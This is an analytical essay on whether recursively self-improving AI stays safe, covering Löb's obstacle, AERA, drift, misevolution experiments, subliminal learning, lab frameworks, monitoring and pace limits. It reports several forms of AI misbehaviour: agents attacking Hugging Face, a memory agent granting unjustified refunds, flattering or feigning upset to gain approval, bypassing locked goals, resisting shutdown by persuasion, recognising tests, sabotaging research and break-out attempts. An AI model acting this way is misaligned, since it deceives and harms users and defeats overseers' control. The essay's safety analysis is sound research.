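*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes a problem that would remain even with true axioms and unlimited time. An agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor that makes decisions by the same standard, which could approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trusting these successors means having a formal proof that whatever they conclude will be true. The problem arises in five steps.

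1. An agent reasons with a set of axioms and rules, *F*, and takes an action only if it can prove in *F* that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't predict, so the agent can't check its actions one by one.
3. The agent can prove that the successor will take only those actions that *F* proves safe.
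4. To conclude that these actions really will be safe, the agent needs a general principle: if *F* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
5. *F* can prove this principle only if it also proves that every possible action is safe, including harmful ones.

The last step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if *F* can prove "if *F* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *F* can prove *S*. The general principle in step 4 includes a statement of this form for every action, so if one of the actions is "erase the hospital's records", *F* would prove that erasing them is safe.

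Löb's proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself, "if *F* proves *L*, then *S* is true". It assumes that *F* can prove the statement "if *F* proves *S*, then *S* is true". The rest of the argument can be carried out within *F*. If *F* proves *L*, it can also prove that it has done so, and these two results together give a proof of *S*. By the assumption, *S* is then true. So if *F* proves *L*, then *S* is true, which is what *L* states. *F* has therefore proved *L*, and with it *S*.

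The argument doesn't depend on any difference between the agent and its successor, so it applies to an exact copy as much as to a radical redesign. One way round it is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let *F*₁ consist of *F*₀ plus the statement that everything *F*₀ proves is true. An agent that uses *F*₁ can then trust a successor that uses *F*₀, but that successor can't trust another in the same way. Repeating the construction gives *F*₂, *F*₃ and so on, and an agent that starts with *F*₁₀ can have a line of only ten successors. Since every successor uses up a level, however little it differs from its predecessor, this method favours a few large steps over many small ones. Chalmers's series of ever more intelligent systems, for example, would use up 49 levels if intelligence rose by 10 per cent per generation and 463 if it rose by 1 per cent. Designers could start with more levels,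 but any finite number would eventually run out.

Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed in 2014. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. If it fully trusts its successor, it can prove that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way about the next, and the button is never pressed.

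Later work has made progress mainly by studying a different kind of agent. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. It uses several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

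One of their assumptions is that the agent knows which option it will later judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this assumption and finds that an error worth 0.1 units of utility can make a self-modification look better than no change by up to 0.1. Unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, it is a permanent obstacle. So the tiling problem has solutions for idealised agents, but not yet for one that is unsure of its own future choices. Tiling also preserves the agent's standard whether that standard is good or bad.

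### Whether small rewrites are easier to prove

Löb's theorem restricts what the machine can prove, but it doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's claim about optimality, which concerns only rewrites the machine has proved worthwhile. Some small rewrites may avoid the restriction. For instance, the machine doesn't have to assume that all its future proofs will be true in order to show that a new routine gives the same outputs as the old one in less time.

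Yampolskiy suspects that it is easier to prove again that code is safe after a small change than to prove that new code is safe. Schmidhuber similarly expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones. His example is an agent that has to avoid hunger. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that leaving for the shops now is better than staying at home, and it can settle the details later.

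Most of a proof about a program with well-separated parts would plausibly still hold after a small edit. If the proof depends on 1,000 smaller results and the edit affects 20 of them, only those 20 need new proofs. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict how much must be proved again, because changing a single number that every part of the program uses could invalidate all 1,000. In a neural network, even brief further training can shift most of the weights slightly, which leaves no separate part whose old proof still holds.

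### AERA's very small parts

AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) does not use proofs. It begins with a small "seed" of basic commands, categories, goals and models. Each model is a short piece of code that links a cause to an effect. When the system observes the cause, it predicts the effect, and when the effect is one of its goals, the cause becomes a subgoal. For example, the system can use a model of how a held object moves with the hand to predict where a cube will go, and to work out that it must grab the cube to move it.

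When a prediction fails or a goal is met unexpectedly, the system adds models that might explain what happened. A new model starts with a low reliability rating, so it has little influence until its predictions have come true. The system deletes models that keep failing. Nivel and colleagues describe this as adding and removing "very small parts" instead of modifying the system wholesale. They argue that the system needs no protection against destructive rewrites, because a new model can do little harm before it has built up a good record.

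In AERA, the program that runs the models stays fixed. The designers also barred the system from rewriting how it manages its motivations, since doing so might let it break their constraints. AERA therefore can't radically redesign itself. If a better system needed a different program to run its models, people would have to write it.

### What the prototype learned

Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype called S1 on conversation. Two people talked in a simulated video call, where each saw the other as an animated figure. S1 received their head and arm movements, their words and the pitch of their voices. After watching for a while, it replaced one of them.

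| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One person tells the other to move cubes and spheres | One person interviews the other about recycling everyday objects |
| Language | A few fixed sentence patterns | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Errors reported afterwards | None | None |

In the first experiment, S1 learned that it could ask the other person to move an object, and it connected the word "there" with pointing. In the second, it had seen interviewers interrupt when time was running out. A person then deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never observed. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted.

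These results are impressive given how little the system knew at the start, but the tests were narrow. The researchers looked for errors by watching videos, and they compared the timing of recurring patterns, such as a question followed by an answer. The participants in the first experiment were two of the system's developers, and in the second S1 talked to someone it had already observed. Each recording in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes. At the pace of the observed interviews, half an hour contains about 200 turns, and 200 turns without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

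The harder task also took about 480 times as much observation. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways words can combine, and they say it was too early to show that the approach would scale up. They don't report whether S1 became better at learning, as opposed to conversation. They also don't describe any test in which the system could have gained by getting round its protected motivations.

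### The five conditions of experience-based AI

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* treats AERA as the first example of a wider class of systems it calls experience-based AI. Steunebrink's 2017 talk *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, which has the same title as the AERA report, lists five conditions for the changes such a system makes to itself.

- Fine-grained: each change involves a very small piece of knowledge.
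- Additive: the new piece joins the old ones instead of overwriting them.
- Tentative: the system tries the piece out before relying on it.
- Rated over time: the system records how well the piece works in use.
- Revertible: the system can take the piece out again.

Steunebrink calls the resulting record a backward-looking "proof". It shows that a change has helped so far, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that a change will help before making it.

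Schmidhuber had already used a related method in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm undoes self-modifications that have not led to faster accumulation of reward. Suppose a program earns 100 points in its first 1,000 steps, changes itself, and earns 150 in the next 1,000. The algorithm keeps the change. The program then changes itself again and earns 120 points in 1,000 steps. This is below its average of 135 per 1,000 steps since the first change, so the algorithm undoes the second change. If the last tasks happened to be harder, it may have undone a good change.

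A good record is also weak evidence about rare failures. If new code fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first 1,000 uses without a failure. A proof could cover the rare case if its axioms described that case correctly. The experience-based approach therefore depends heavily on good measurement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, 2026) identifies measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the field's most neglected area.

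In present systems, the five conditions fit a harness much better than a network's weights. Developers can add a tool or an instruction to a harness, record how well it works and delete it later. Training instead spreads each lesson across weights that also store everything else. Developers can restore a saved copy of the weights, but they then lose everything the network learned after they saved it.

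### What reverting the code leaves behind

Restoring old code doesn't undo what the new code did. If a system has sent an email, spent money or helped to train another model, those effects remain after the change is removed. An agent may also have written notes to a file, and the restored version could read them and continue what the changed version was doing. Engineers can restore every file along with the code in a sealed test environment, but they can't do the same for the internet.

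Removing one change can also be difficult when others have followed it. Suppose a system has made 50 small changes and the third turns out to be harmful. The 47 later changes may depend on it, or the system may have kept them only because they worked well alongside it. Engineers can either return to the version before the third change and lose all the later improvements, or remove the third change alone and run a combination nobody has tested.

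It also matters who can reverse a change. AERA deletes its own models when they perform badly by its own measures. Nivel and colleagues write that no outside operator can directly control such a system's behaviour, and that people can only give it instructions, which it evaluates against what it knows. So the system could delete a model that its overseers wanted to keep, or keep a model they disliked if it predicted well. An archive of old versions that the system can't alter, like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives people a more dependable way to undo changes.

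### Whether a protected core stays protected

Both designs try to preserve a system's goals while the rest of it changes. A Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including its goal, so the goal is protected only by the requirement that any change to it be provably better by the present goal. AERA locks its motivations, which requires no proofs, but the lock has to cover the right things. *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes between changes to a low-level rule, to a control rule, and to the norm by which the system evaluates its own revisions. Locking one of these leaves the others free to change.

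One of S1's fixed goals was to please the interviewer, which the researchers defined as the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking a new question. Suppose a more capable version learned that people thank it sooner if it flatters them or pretends to be upset. Its behaviour would change even though the lock had kept its goal the same.

Control rules can also weaken a locked goal. Some of AERA's built-in goals are constraints, and the architecture includes a way to lower the priority of some of these goals when the system is overloaded. The self-management that could use it was working in 2013, although S1 did not use it in the tests. If a constraint's priority fell far enough, the constraint could stop having any effect even though it was still in the code.

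*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* concedes that a system might bypass a goal it can't delete, for example by altering its own hardware, and that careful programming can't prevent this. It proposes educating the system, with teachers repeatedly testing whether it understands its constraints and has come to value them. Steunebrink argues that a controller must be at least as powerful as whatever it controls, so a system that far outgrows people can only control itself. Its values therefore have to become stable before it can use force or persuasion to stop someone from switching it off. He calls this point the "deadline of control".

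His premise is too strong as a general rule, since a person can unplug a computer that always beats them at chess. It becomes more plausible once a system can influence the people who could unplug it. The tests would then have to distinguish a system that values a constraint from one that only understands it, but a system that understands its constraints well would also know which answers the teachers wanted.

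Steunebrink opposed a draft principle for AI design that would have required a self-modifying system to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". He thought it missed the main problem, which was getting the AI to understand how chains of events lead to violations. Verifying a full system is probably infeasible for large neural networks, but engineers could prove something narrower. For example, they might prove that no command reaches the network connection without passing a permission check, and keep that check outside the part the system can change. The proof would hold however much the rest of the system grew, as long as the system found no other way to connect. It would not show whether the permitted commands together did any harm.

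## Overseeing a system that changes in many small steps

Engineers who can prove only a narrow property of a system have to test the rest, and retest it whenever the system changes. Small changes should make retesting easier. If a new version differs from the last by one tool or one short round of training, most of the earlier test results probably still apply, and the engineers can concentrate on what the change could have affected.

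Faults are also easier to trace when each version differs from the last by a single change. If version 40 behaves well and version 41 does not, the engineers know which change to undo. If version 41 contains fifty changes, they can find a single faulty one in about six tests by repeatedly switching off half of the remaining candidates. But if the fault comes from two changes that are harmless separately, there are 1,225 possible pairs to consider.

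After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL) on hold. In RL, a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first did smaller-scale training to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

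### Using a trusted version to check the next

Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI, iterated amplification, also relies on small steps, so that people never have to judge a far more capable system unaided. A person starts with a weak assistant they have good reason to trust. Working with many copies of it, they can judge answers that would be too hard for the person or a single copy alone, so this team can train and check a slightly more capable assistant. If the new assistant passes, the person repeats the process with many copies of it, so that at every stage the team is stronger than the assistant it checks.

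It is difficult to choose which version of the system should check the new ones. Suppose each version is 1 per cent more capable than the last. If the engineers keep using the first version as the checker, because they know it best, then after 70 steps it has to check a system twice as capable as itself. If they use each new version to check the next, the gap stays at 1 per cent, but a flaw that gets past one check can weaken all the later ones.

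A predecessor may also miss the same things as its successor, since both learned from much of the same data. A supervision method that works at one level may not work at the next, as Anthropic found when it tried its agents' method on larger models.

A similar design also does not guarantee similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Staff observed failures that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. The model's persistence was useful for hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A tester who assumed that it would fail in the same ways as its predecessors would have checked for the wrong failures.

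### How small risks add up

Even if each step is very safe, a long series may not be. Suppose each change independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that the testers miss. The chance of at least one such fault after *n* changes is 1 − 0.999^*n*. It reaches 20 per cent after about 223 changes, the same risk as a single redesign with a 20 per cent chance of such a fault. After 1,000 changes it is about 63 per cent.

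An additional check that catches 90 per cent of these faults lowers the risk per change to 0.01 per cent and the risk over 1,000 changes to about 10 per cent. A second check of the same quality would cut that 10 per cent to about 1 per cent if it failed independently of the first, but would add nothing if it missed the same kinds of fault.

If the redesign and the 1,000 small changes would lead to equally good systems, the small changes are safer only if each has less than about a 0.022 per cent chance of a serious missed fault. This would be hard to show. Even if auditors eventually found every such fault, they would need to see about 13,000 changes in a row without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.022 per cent.

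The 63 per cent figure also assumes that the risks from each change are independent. If the risk came mostly from one flaw in the testing procedure that affected every change, either many faults would get through or none would. The chance of at least one would then be lower than 63 per cent, but a system with one fault would probably have many.

The calculation is biased against small steps in one respect, because it assumes that testers get only one chance to find each fault. If every later review has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given old fault, a fault survives for about 100 versions on average. The chance that the current version contains one then levels off near 10 per cent instead of continuing to rise. This advantage of proceeding slowly disappears if the fault does its damage quickly, or if the system that contains the fault also does the reviews.

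### Random drift and drift in one direction

A system can also become unsafe without any single serious fault. Suppose a system refuses 90 per cent of a set of harmful requests, and each new version shifts that rate by 0.05 percentage points.

If the shifts are equally likely to go up or down, they mostly cancel out. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 1,000 versions it is about 1.6 points. If every shift goes down, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and after 1,000 versions the system refuses 40 per cent of the requests.

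Real changes would probably combine steady and random shifts. If the random shifts are ten times as large as the steady one, an observer will see only noise at first. But the steady part catches up after about 100 versions, when each accounts for roughly 5 points. After 1,000 versions, the steady part accounts for 50 points and the random part for about 16.

Self-improvement may cause drift in one direction, because a loop that keeps whatever raises a score will tend to discard behaviour that lowers it. If refusing a request or double-checking an action lowers the score slightly, many of the accepted changes will weaken that behaviour, although nobody intended this.

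A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before would miss both kinds of drift. A rule that rejects any version more than one point worse than its predecessor would allow every change in the example. Each change is only 0.05 points, and measuring it with a standard error half that size would take nearly 3 million test requests per version. After 100 versions of steady decline, however, the system is 5 points below the original. Testing both with about 2,200 requests each measures that difference with a standard error of one point, which is small enough to show the decline clearly. Comparing neighbouring versions also fails to reveal an old fault that both contain.

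The remedy is to keep a fixed reference and limit the total change from it. But the reference becomes less useful over time. A test that was hard for the first version may be trivial for the hundredth, which may also do things the first could not. If engineers replace the old tests with harder ones, they can no longer compare new versions with the first. They would have to keep the old tests while adding new ones, and keep some tests out of the improvement loop so that the system doesn't learn to pass them without becoming safer.

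### What happened when agents modified themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of decline in agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They used "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour. Unlike in many earlier experiments, they did not deliberately train the agents on harmful examples.

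To study changes to the weights, the researchers used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. They trained two versions of a model with 7 billion weights for 200 steps and measured every ten steps how often each version responded safely to harmful requests. Safety declined gradually during training. This looks like drift in one direction, since some of the measurements would have risen if the drift were random. The decline happened even when the data a model generated for itself contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful text would not have prevented it.

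Changes to memory caused a different kind of failure. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation between users and a customer service agent that stored its past experiences. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test queries. Its safety score stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. With only ten queries per test, each answer moves the score by ten points, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. But the incident shows how one small change to memory can abruptly alter an agent's behaviour. If the researchers had tested only at rounds 50 and 100, the agent could have given unjustified refunds for more than 40 rounds before anyone noticed.

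The researchers could find the cause because the agent had recorded a few dozen separate experiences, which supports the argument that small steps are easier to trace. Tracing a gradual change across billions of weights would have been much harder.

In another experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down general strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code, with these strategies in its instructions. In a separate test, a program searched for 20 rounds for a better workflow for ordinary programming tasks. The table gives the results before each process, after it, and after the researchers added a short warning as a remedy.

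| Part that changed | Response to requests for harmful code | Before | After | After with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent's weights did not change. Its refusals fell more than its successful requests rose, because many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't produce working harmful code. The new workflow looked innocuous, and someone who reviewed the change by reading it would probably have approved it. The workflow made three attempts at each task and picked the best, but it tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for harmful requests was often the most dangerous.

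The warnings helped but did not restore the original level of safety. Updating the weights with a short round of safety training after self-training also fell short. It raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its initial level.

Adding a tool is another small, easily reversible change. Shao and colleagues also tested how well agents check the tools they add. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn these into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. When told to look for security risks first, the same model refused 69 per cent of the time. Both figures are well below the 90 per cent in the earlier calculation. If each step carries a 0.1 per cent risk before the check, catching 69 per cent of faults leaves a risk of about 27 per cent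 over 1,000 steps, and catching 7.3 per cent leaves about 60 per cent.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement procedures rewarded only performance. A procedure that also tested each change for safety and rejected any that failed might do much better. The results are strong evidence that self-improvement does not preserve safety by default, but weaker evidence about how well careful oversight would work.

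### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter on training data would also fail to stop subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that the experimenters tell one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it does something unrelated, such as continuing a series of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The numbers contain no mention of cats, but the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and shows the same trait in its answers to other questions.

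Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in another open model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. But Cloud and colleagues did not find it when teacher and student came from different base models. A plausible explanation is that two models with the same starting weights store related things in the same places, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves the student's other behaviour towards the teacher's.

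This is a problem for the argument from trusted predecessors. Small steps usually keep the same base model, and earlier versions often generate the training data for later ones. A hidden trait in one version could therefore reach its successors through data that looks harmless to every reviewer. A new model with a different base would be less likely to pick up the trait this way, but it would lack the other advantages of a small step. Engineers could get some of the same protection by using a model with a different base to check new versions or generate their training data.

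It is still unclear how serious this is for real laboratories. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, a developer who trains all the weights might not see the effect. The results from OpenAI's models can't settle the question because, according to the paper, the company doesn't disclose how its customers' training runs work.

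### Testing at fixed intervals

Companies can't run every safety test on every small change, so they need rules for when to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early company policies and found that all three set out when and how often to run evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Some early policies called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown by a fixed multiple. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

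Under such a rule, many small steps eventually trigger a test, because the rule measures growth from the last tested model, not from the last version. Suppose the company tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last test. If each update adds 5 per cent, the 29th update triggers a new test, because 1.05²⁹ is about 4.1.

The trigger is hard to measure because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. With a fixed amount of computing power, a fourfold gain in effective compute would take two years if efficiency doubled each year, but about seven months if it grew tenfold each year. A company could therefore pass the trigger long before it realised. Changes to a harness are even harder to count. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains involved no training, so they would not appear in effective compute unless someone converted them into an equivalent amount of training.

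### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

Company frameworks now rely more on thresholds of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for AI self-improvement.

- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet stricter security standards.
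- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. The framework accepts either of two signs of this. One is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is an improvement of a whole model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

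Both thresholds use 2024 as a fixed reference, which guards well against drift. If OpenAI compared its pace each quarter with the previous quarter's, a steady acceleration might never look alarming. But comparing with 2024 gets harder each year, since researchers who now work with AI all day can only guess how productive they would be without it.

The speed part of the Critical threshold also doesn't limit how much progress can happen before it applies. If the pace of research doubles every six months, it takes about 14 months to reach five times the 2024 pace, and by then the company has made almost three years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Confirming the higher pace takes another three months, which adds 15 months' worth. Abilities that the company's safeguards can't handle could appear during that time without an obvious change on any one date. The other sign of Critical capability,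 a superhuman research agent, might give an earlier warning.

Another gap concerns which models the company tests. OpenAI applies the framework to every new frontier model it plans to release, and to incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But a footnote states that a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and distilling means training a model to imitate another.) The footnote doesn't specify which earlier model to compare the new one with. If a company makes 20 rounds of fine-tuning and each adds 3 per cent to some measure of capability, no version is much better than the one before it, but the last is 81 per cent above the original model.

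The framework has a safeguard against this, because it covers any update that could plausibly reach a threshold, however small. The safeguard works only if someone keeps a running total of the increases. A simple amendment would be to measure every increase relative to the last fully tested model.

These rules may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers released models, but covers internal use only in some cases. A self-improvement loop could run inside the company for a long time before any release.

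In a September 2026 post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. A gradual approach makes this commitment harder to apply. If AI leads a quarter of the work one month and a few per cent more the next, people may keep a formal role in research long after their decisions stop mattering much.

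### Safety cases for training

Another approach is to require an argument that the whole system is safe, rather than a test of how far it has changed. Aviation and nuclear power use such arguments, called safety cases. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, required something similar for models that might pursue goals of their own. The company had to "develop an affirmative case" that it had identified the most immediate risks and reduced them to an acceptable level, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

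OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The company described full safety cases as a long-term aim, because AI models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several of the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating during training, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if the rate passes a set limit. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them later, and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

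Fixed limits of this kind would catch gradual change. If a developer stops whenever a model recognises more than, say, 10 per cent of its tests, the limit applies whether the rate rose in one jump or in fifty small steps. The limit would lose this advantage if developers reset it for each new model to slightly above the last one's rate. Permanent records also help, because they let investigators compare today's behaviour with behaviour from many versions ago.

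But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. Two of the sharpest declines that Shao and colleagues found, in memory and workflow, involved no training.

By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety-case process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed test environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and the reviews at each stage cover both the model and its safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models regularly try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses.

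A review between stages works well for a new model but less well for one that keeps changing within a stage. An agent that employees use every day could build up memories and tools for months without moving to a new stage. Continuous monitoring has to cover that period, and OpenAI says it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The system it described in August examines a model's internal activity as the model produces each word or part of a word. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. It can catch an agent that tries to steal data, regardless of which changes led the agent to do so. It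 is less suited to detecting a gradual rise in ability, because an agent can become more capable without doing anything forbidden.

### Limits on the pace of growth

Some proposals would limit how fast AI may improve so that testers can keep up. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post, suggests capping growth in the computing power of the largest training runs at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is 58 per cent a year, or about 3.9 per cent a month, and would allow a hundredfold increase every decade. The post put the actual growth rate at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.

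The cap would slow growth in physical compute but not improvements in algorithms, which are most relevant to self-improvement. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow nearly fivefold a year under the cap. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would grow about sixteenfold. A system that improved its own algorithms could therefore speed up its progress without exceeding the cap.

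A cap on the growth of measured capability would avoid that problem but create another. Suppose a law allowed capability to rise by 5 per cent a month on some agreed scale. A company could comply every month and still raise its system's capability by about 80 per cent in a year. If systems become dangerous at a certain level, the cap would delay them from reaching it but would not show when they had. The law would also need a fixed threshold, and monthly measurements precise enough to distinguish a 5 per cent rise from a 7 per cent one.

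AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes several ways to slow development in the United States without a monthly cap of this kind. One is to require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. The government would measure capability and adjust these shares. AI Futures Project acknowledges that fixed shares would gain most of the extra time while systems were still fairly weak, although that time would be more useful later, when the systems were dangerous.

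In the long run, AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1 per cent a month. Because the assessors would judge the level of risk, a gradual rise would count as much as a sudden one. But small monthly risks accumulate. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, the total would reach 40 per cent after about 17 months. AI Futures Project compares about the same total with a 75 per cent risk at full speed in its own example, and calls the 1 per cent threshold "enormously high". A company could meet the monthly limit throughout while the total kept rising, so the law would also need a limit on the total.

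The easiest of its proposals to check is a delay, under which companies would be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project argues that this would postpone when an AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends, and that the public would usually get a model before it began to work on its successors. The delay would also make each generation in the loop take at least nine months. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, lengthening the cycle from three months to nine would reduce the maximum growth of an extra improvement over a year from about fivefold to about 1.7-fold.

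The delay lasts a fixed time, so it works even if nobody detects when a system gradually crosses a threshold. But it needs a clear date when training finished. If a company adjusted a model's weights a little every week, regulators would have to decide whether each adjustment restarted the nine months. If the adjustments didn't restart the delay, the model could end up far more capable than the version that had completed it. And if the rule covered only weights, a company could keep improving the harness around a nine-month-old model every day.

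## Whether safeguards carry over to a redesigned system

Unlike gradual change, a radical redesign would be obvious to everyone when it happened, so a laboratory that replaced its architecture could restart the nine-month delay and repeat every test. It would need to do both, because much of what engineers know about an AI system applies only to one particular design. A new design may not preserve the behaviour that training produced or the meaning of the system's goals, and earlier test results and tools for reading a network's internal activity may not apply to it.

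### Test results and trained behaviour

A good safety record is evidence about the next version only if that version resembles the earlier ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of a failure on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* attempts without one. After 40 similar versions with no serious fault, this gives about 2.4 per cent for version 41. If version 41 is a redesign, though, arguably only earlier redesigns should count. If there has been only one, and it went well, the rule gives 33 per cent. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the danger, but the gap shows how much of a record's value depends on the versions being similar.

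Engineers can run the old tests on the new system, but they wrote those tests to catch the old system's failures. Testing is harder still if the new design keeps learning while people use it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects future AI to work more like the brain, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a system might not understand something during a test but work it out later, so the result would describe the system only as it was when tested.

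A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights, which a new network layout usually can't use. Developers then have to train the behaviour again, and the same training can produce a different result because different aims can earn the same reward. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

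Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The AI had learned to pursue something that correlated with the reward in training, and it kept pursuing it when the correlation no longer held. Two networks with different designs could therefore earn the same training score even if one had learned to value keys and the other chests.

### Tools for reading a network

Engineers sometimes examine a network with a probe, a simple formula that they fit to the network's internal numbers. A probe might estimate, for example, whether a model believes what it is writing. A probe that multiplies each of 4,000 internal numbers by a fixed amount and adds up the results can't run on a network with 6,000. It could run on a new network with 4,000, but the answer would probably be meaningless because the numbers would stand for different things. The engineers would have to collect labelled examples and fit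 a new probe.

Research on convergence suggests that capable networks learn many of the same broad categories. If so, a concept that engineers found in the old network probably exists somewhere in the new one. But the similarities between networks are coarse, and safety may depend on a fine distinction, such as the one between a mistake and a lie.

Most probes would still work if engineers redesigned only the harness, because the model would be unchanged. However, the new harness might put the model in situations that the engineers didn't use when they fitted the probes.

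### When a goal loses its meaning

A system can also keep its goal exactly as written but lose track of what the goal refers to. Peter de Blanc, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, named this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that an agent uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new description of the world may not include them at all. It has to decide what its goal means before it can make plans.

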